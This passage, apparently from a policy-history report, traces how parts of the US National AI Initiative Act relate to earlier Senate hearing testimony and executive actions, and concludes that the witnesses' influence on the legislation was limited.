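| National AI Advisory Committee | Cantwell and Young's advisory committee | A separate commission on AI and national security | First members named in April 2022 |
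| NIST framework for managing AI risks | Felten: best practices from NIST. Blunt: a voluntary framework | NIST's standards plan, August 2019 | Framework published in January 2023 |
| National AI Research Institutes | Castro, Espinel and Felten: more research money | NSF programme, launched in October 2019 | First institutes announced in August 2020, before the Act passed |
| Task force on a shared national research resource | Castro and Espinel: open government data | White House request for views on federal data, July 2019 | Final report in January 2023; NSF pilot from January 2024 |

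Each of the five parts has some counterpart in the hearings, but that is weaker evidence of influence than it looks, because the same common requests for research money, skilled workers and coordination also appeared in the 2016 strategic plan and the executive order. Three of the parts also gave a legal basis to work that the executive branch had already started. The main text came from a House committee two months after the last hearing.

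The clearest documented link between the hearings and legislation is the Industries of the Future Act, which the chairman introduced before the testimony and promoted at his own hearing. A version was enacted within a year. The advisory committee is a plausible second case, because Cantwell had proposed one in 2017 and was the Commerce Committee's ranking member when Congress created one. Schatz likewise announced a commission and later sponsored a bill with a coordination office. All three senators already wanted legislation, and there is little sign that a witness changed anyone's mind. On the NIST framework, Congress did the opposite of what the witness responsible for that work had advised.

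Two witnesses later took charge of parts of this work. In 2025, Kratsios became director of the White House science office, which gave him authority over the office the Act had created, and Gil became the Energy Department's under secretary for science. When Moran asked in 2017 which agencies Congress should fund for AI research, Gil had added the Energy Department to the senator's list because of its powerful computers.
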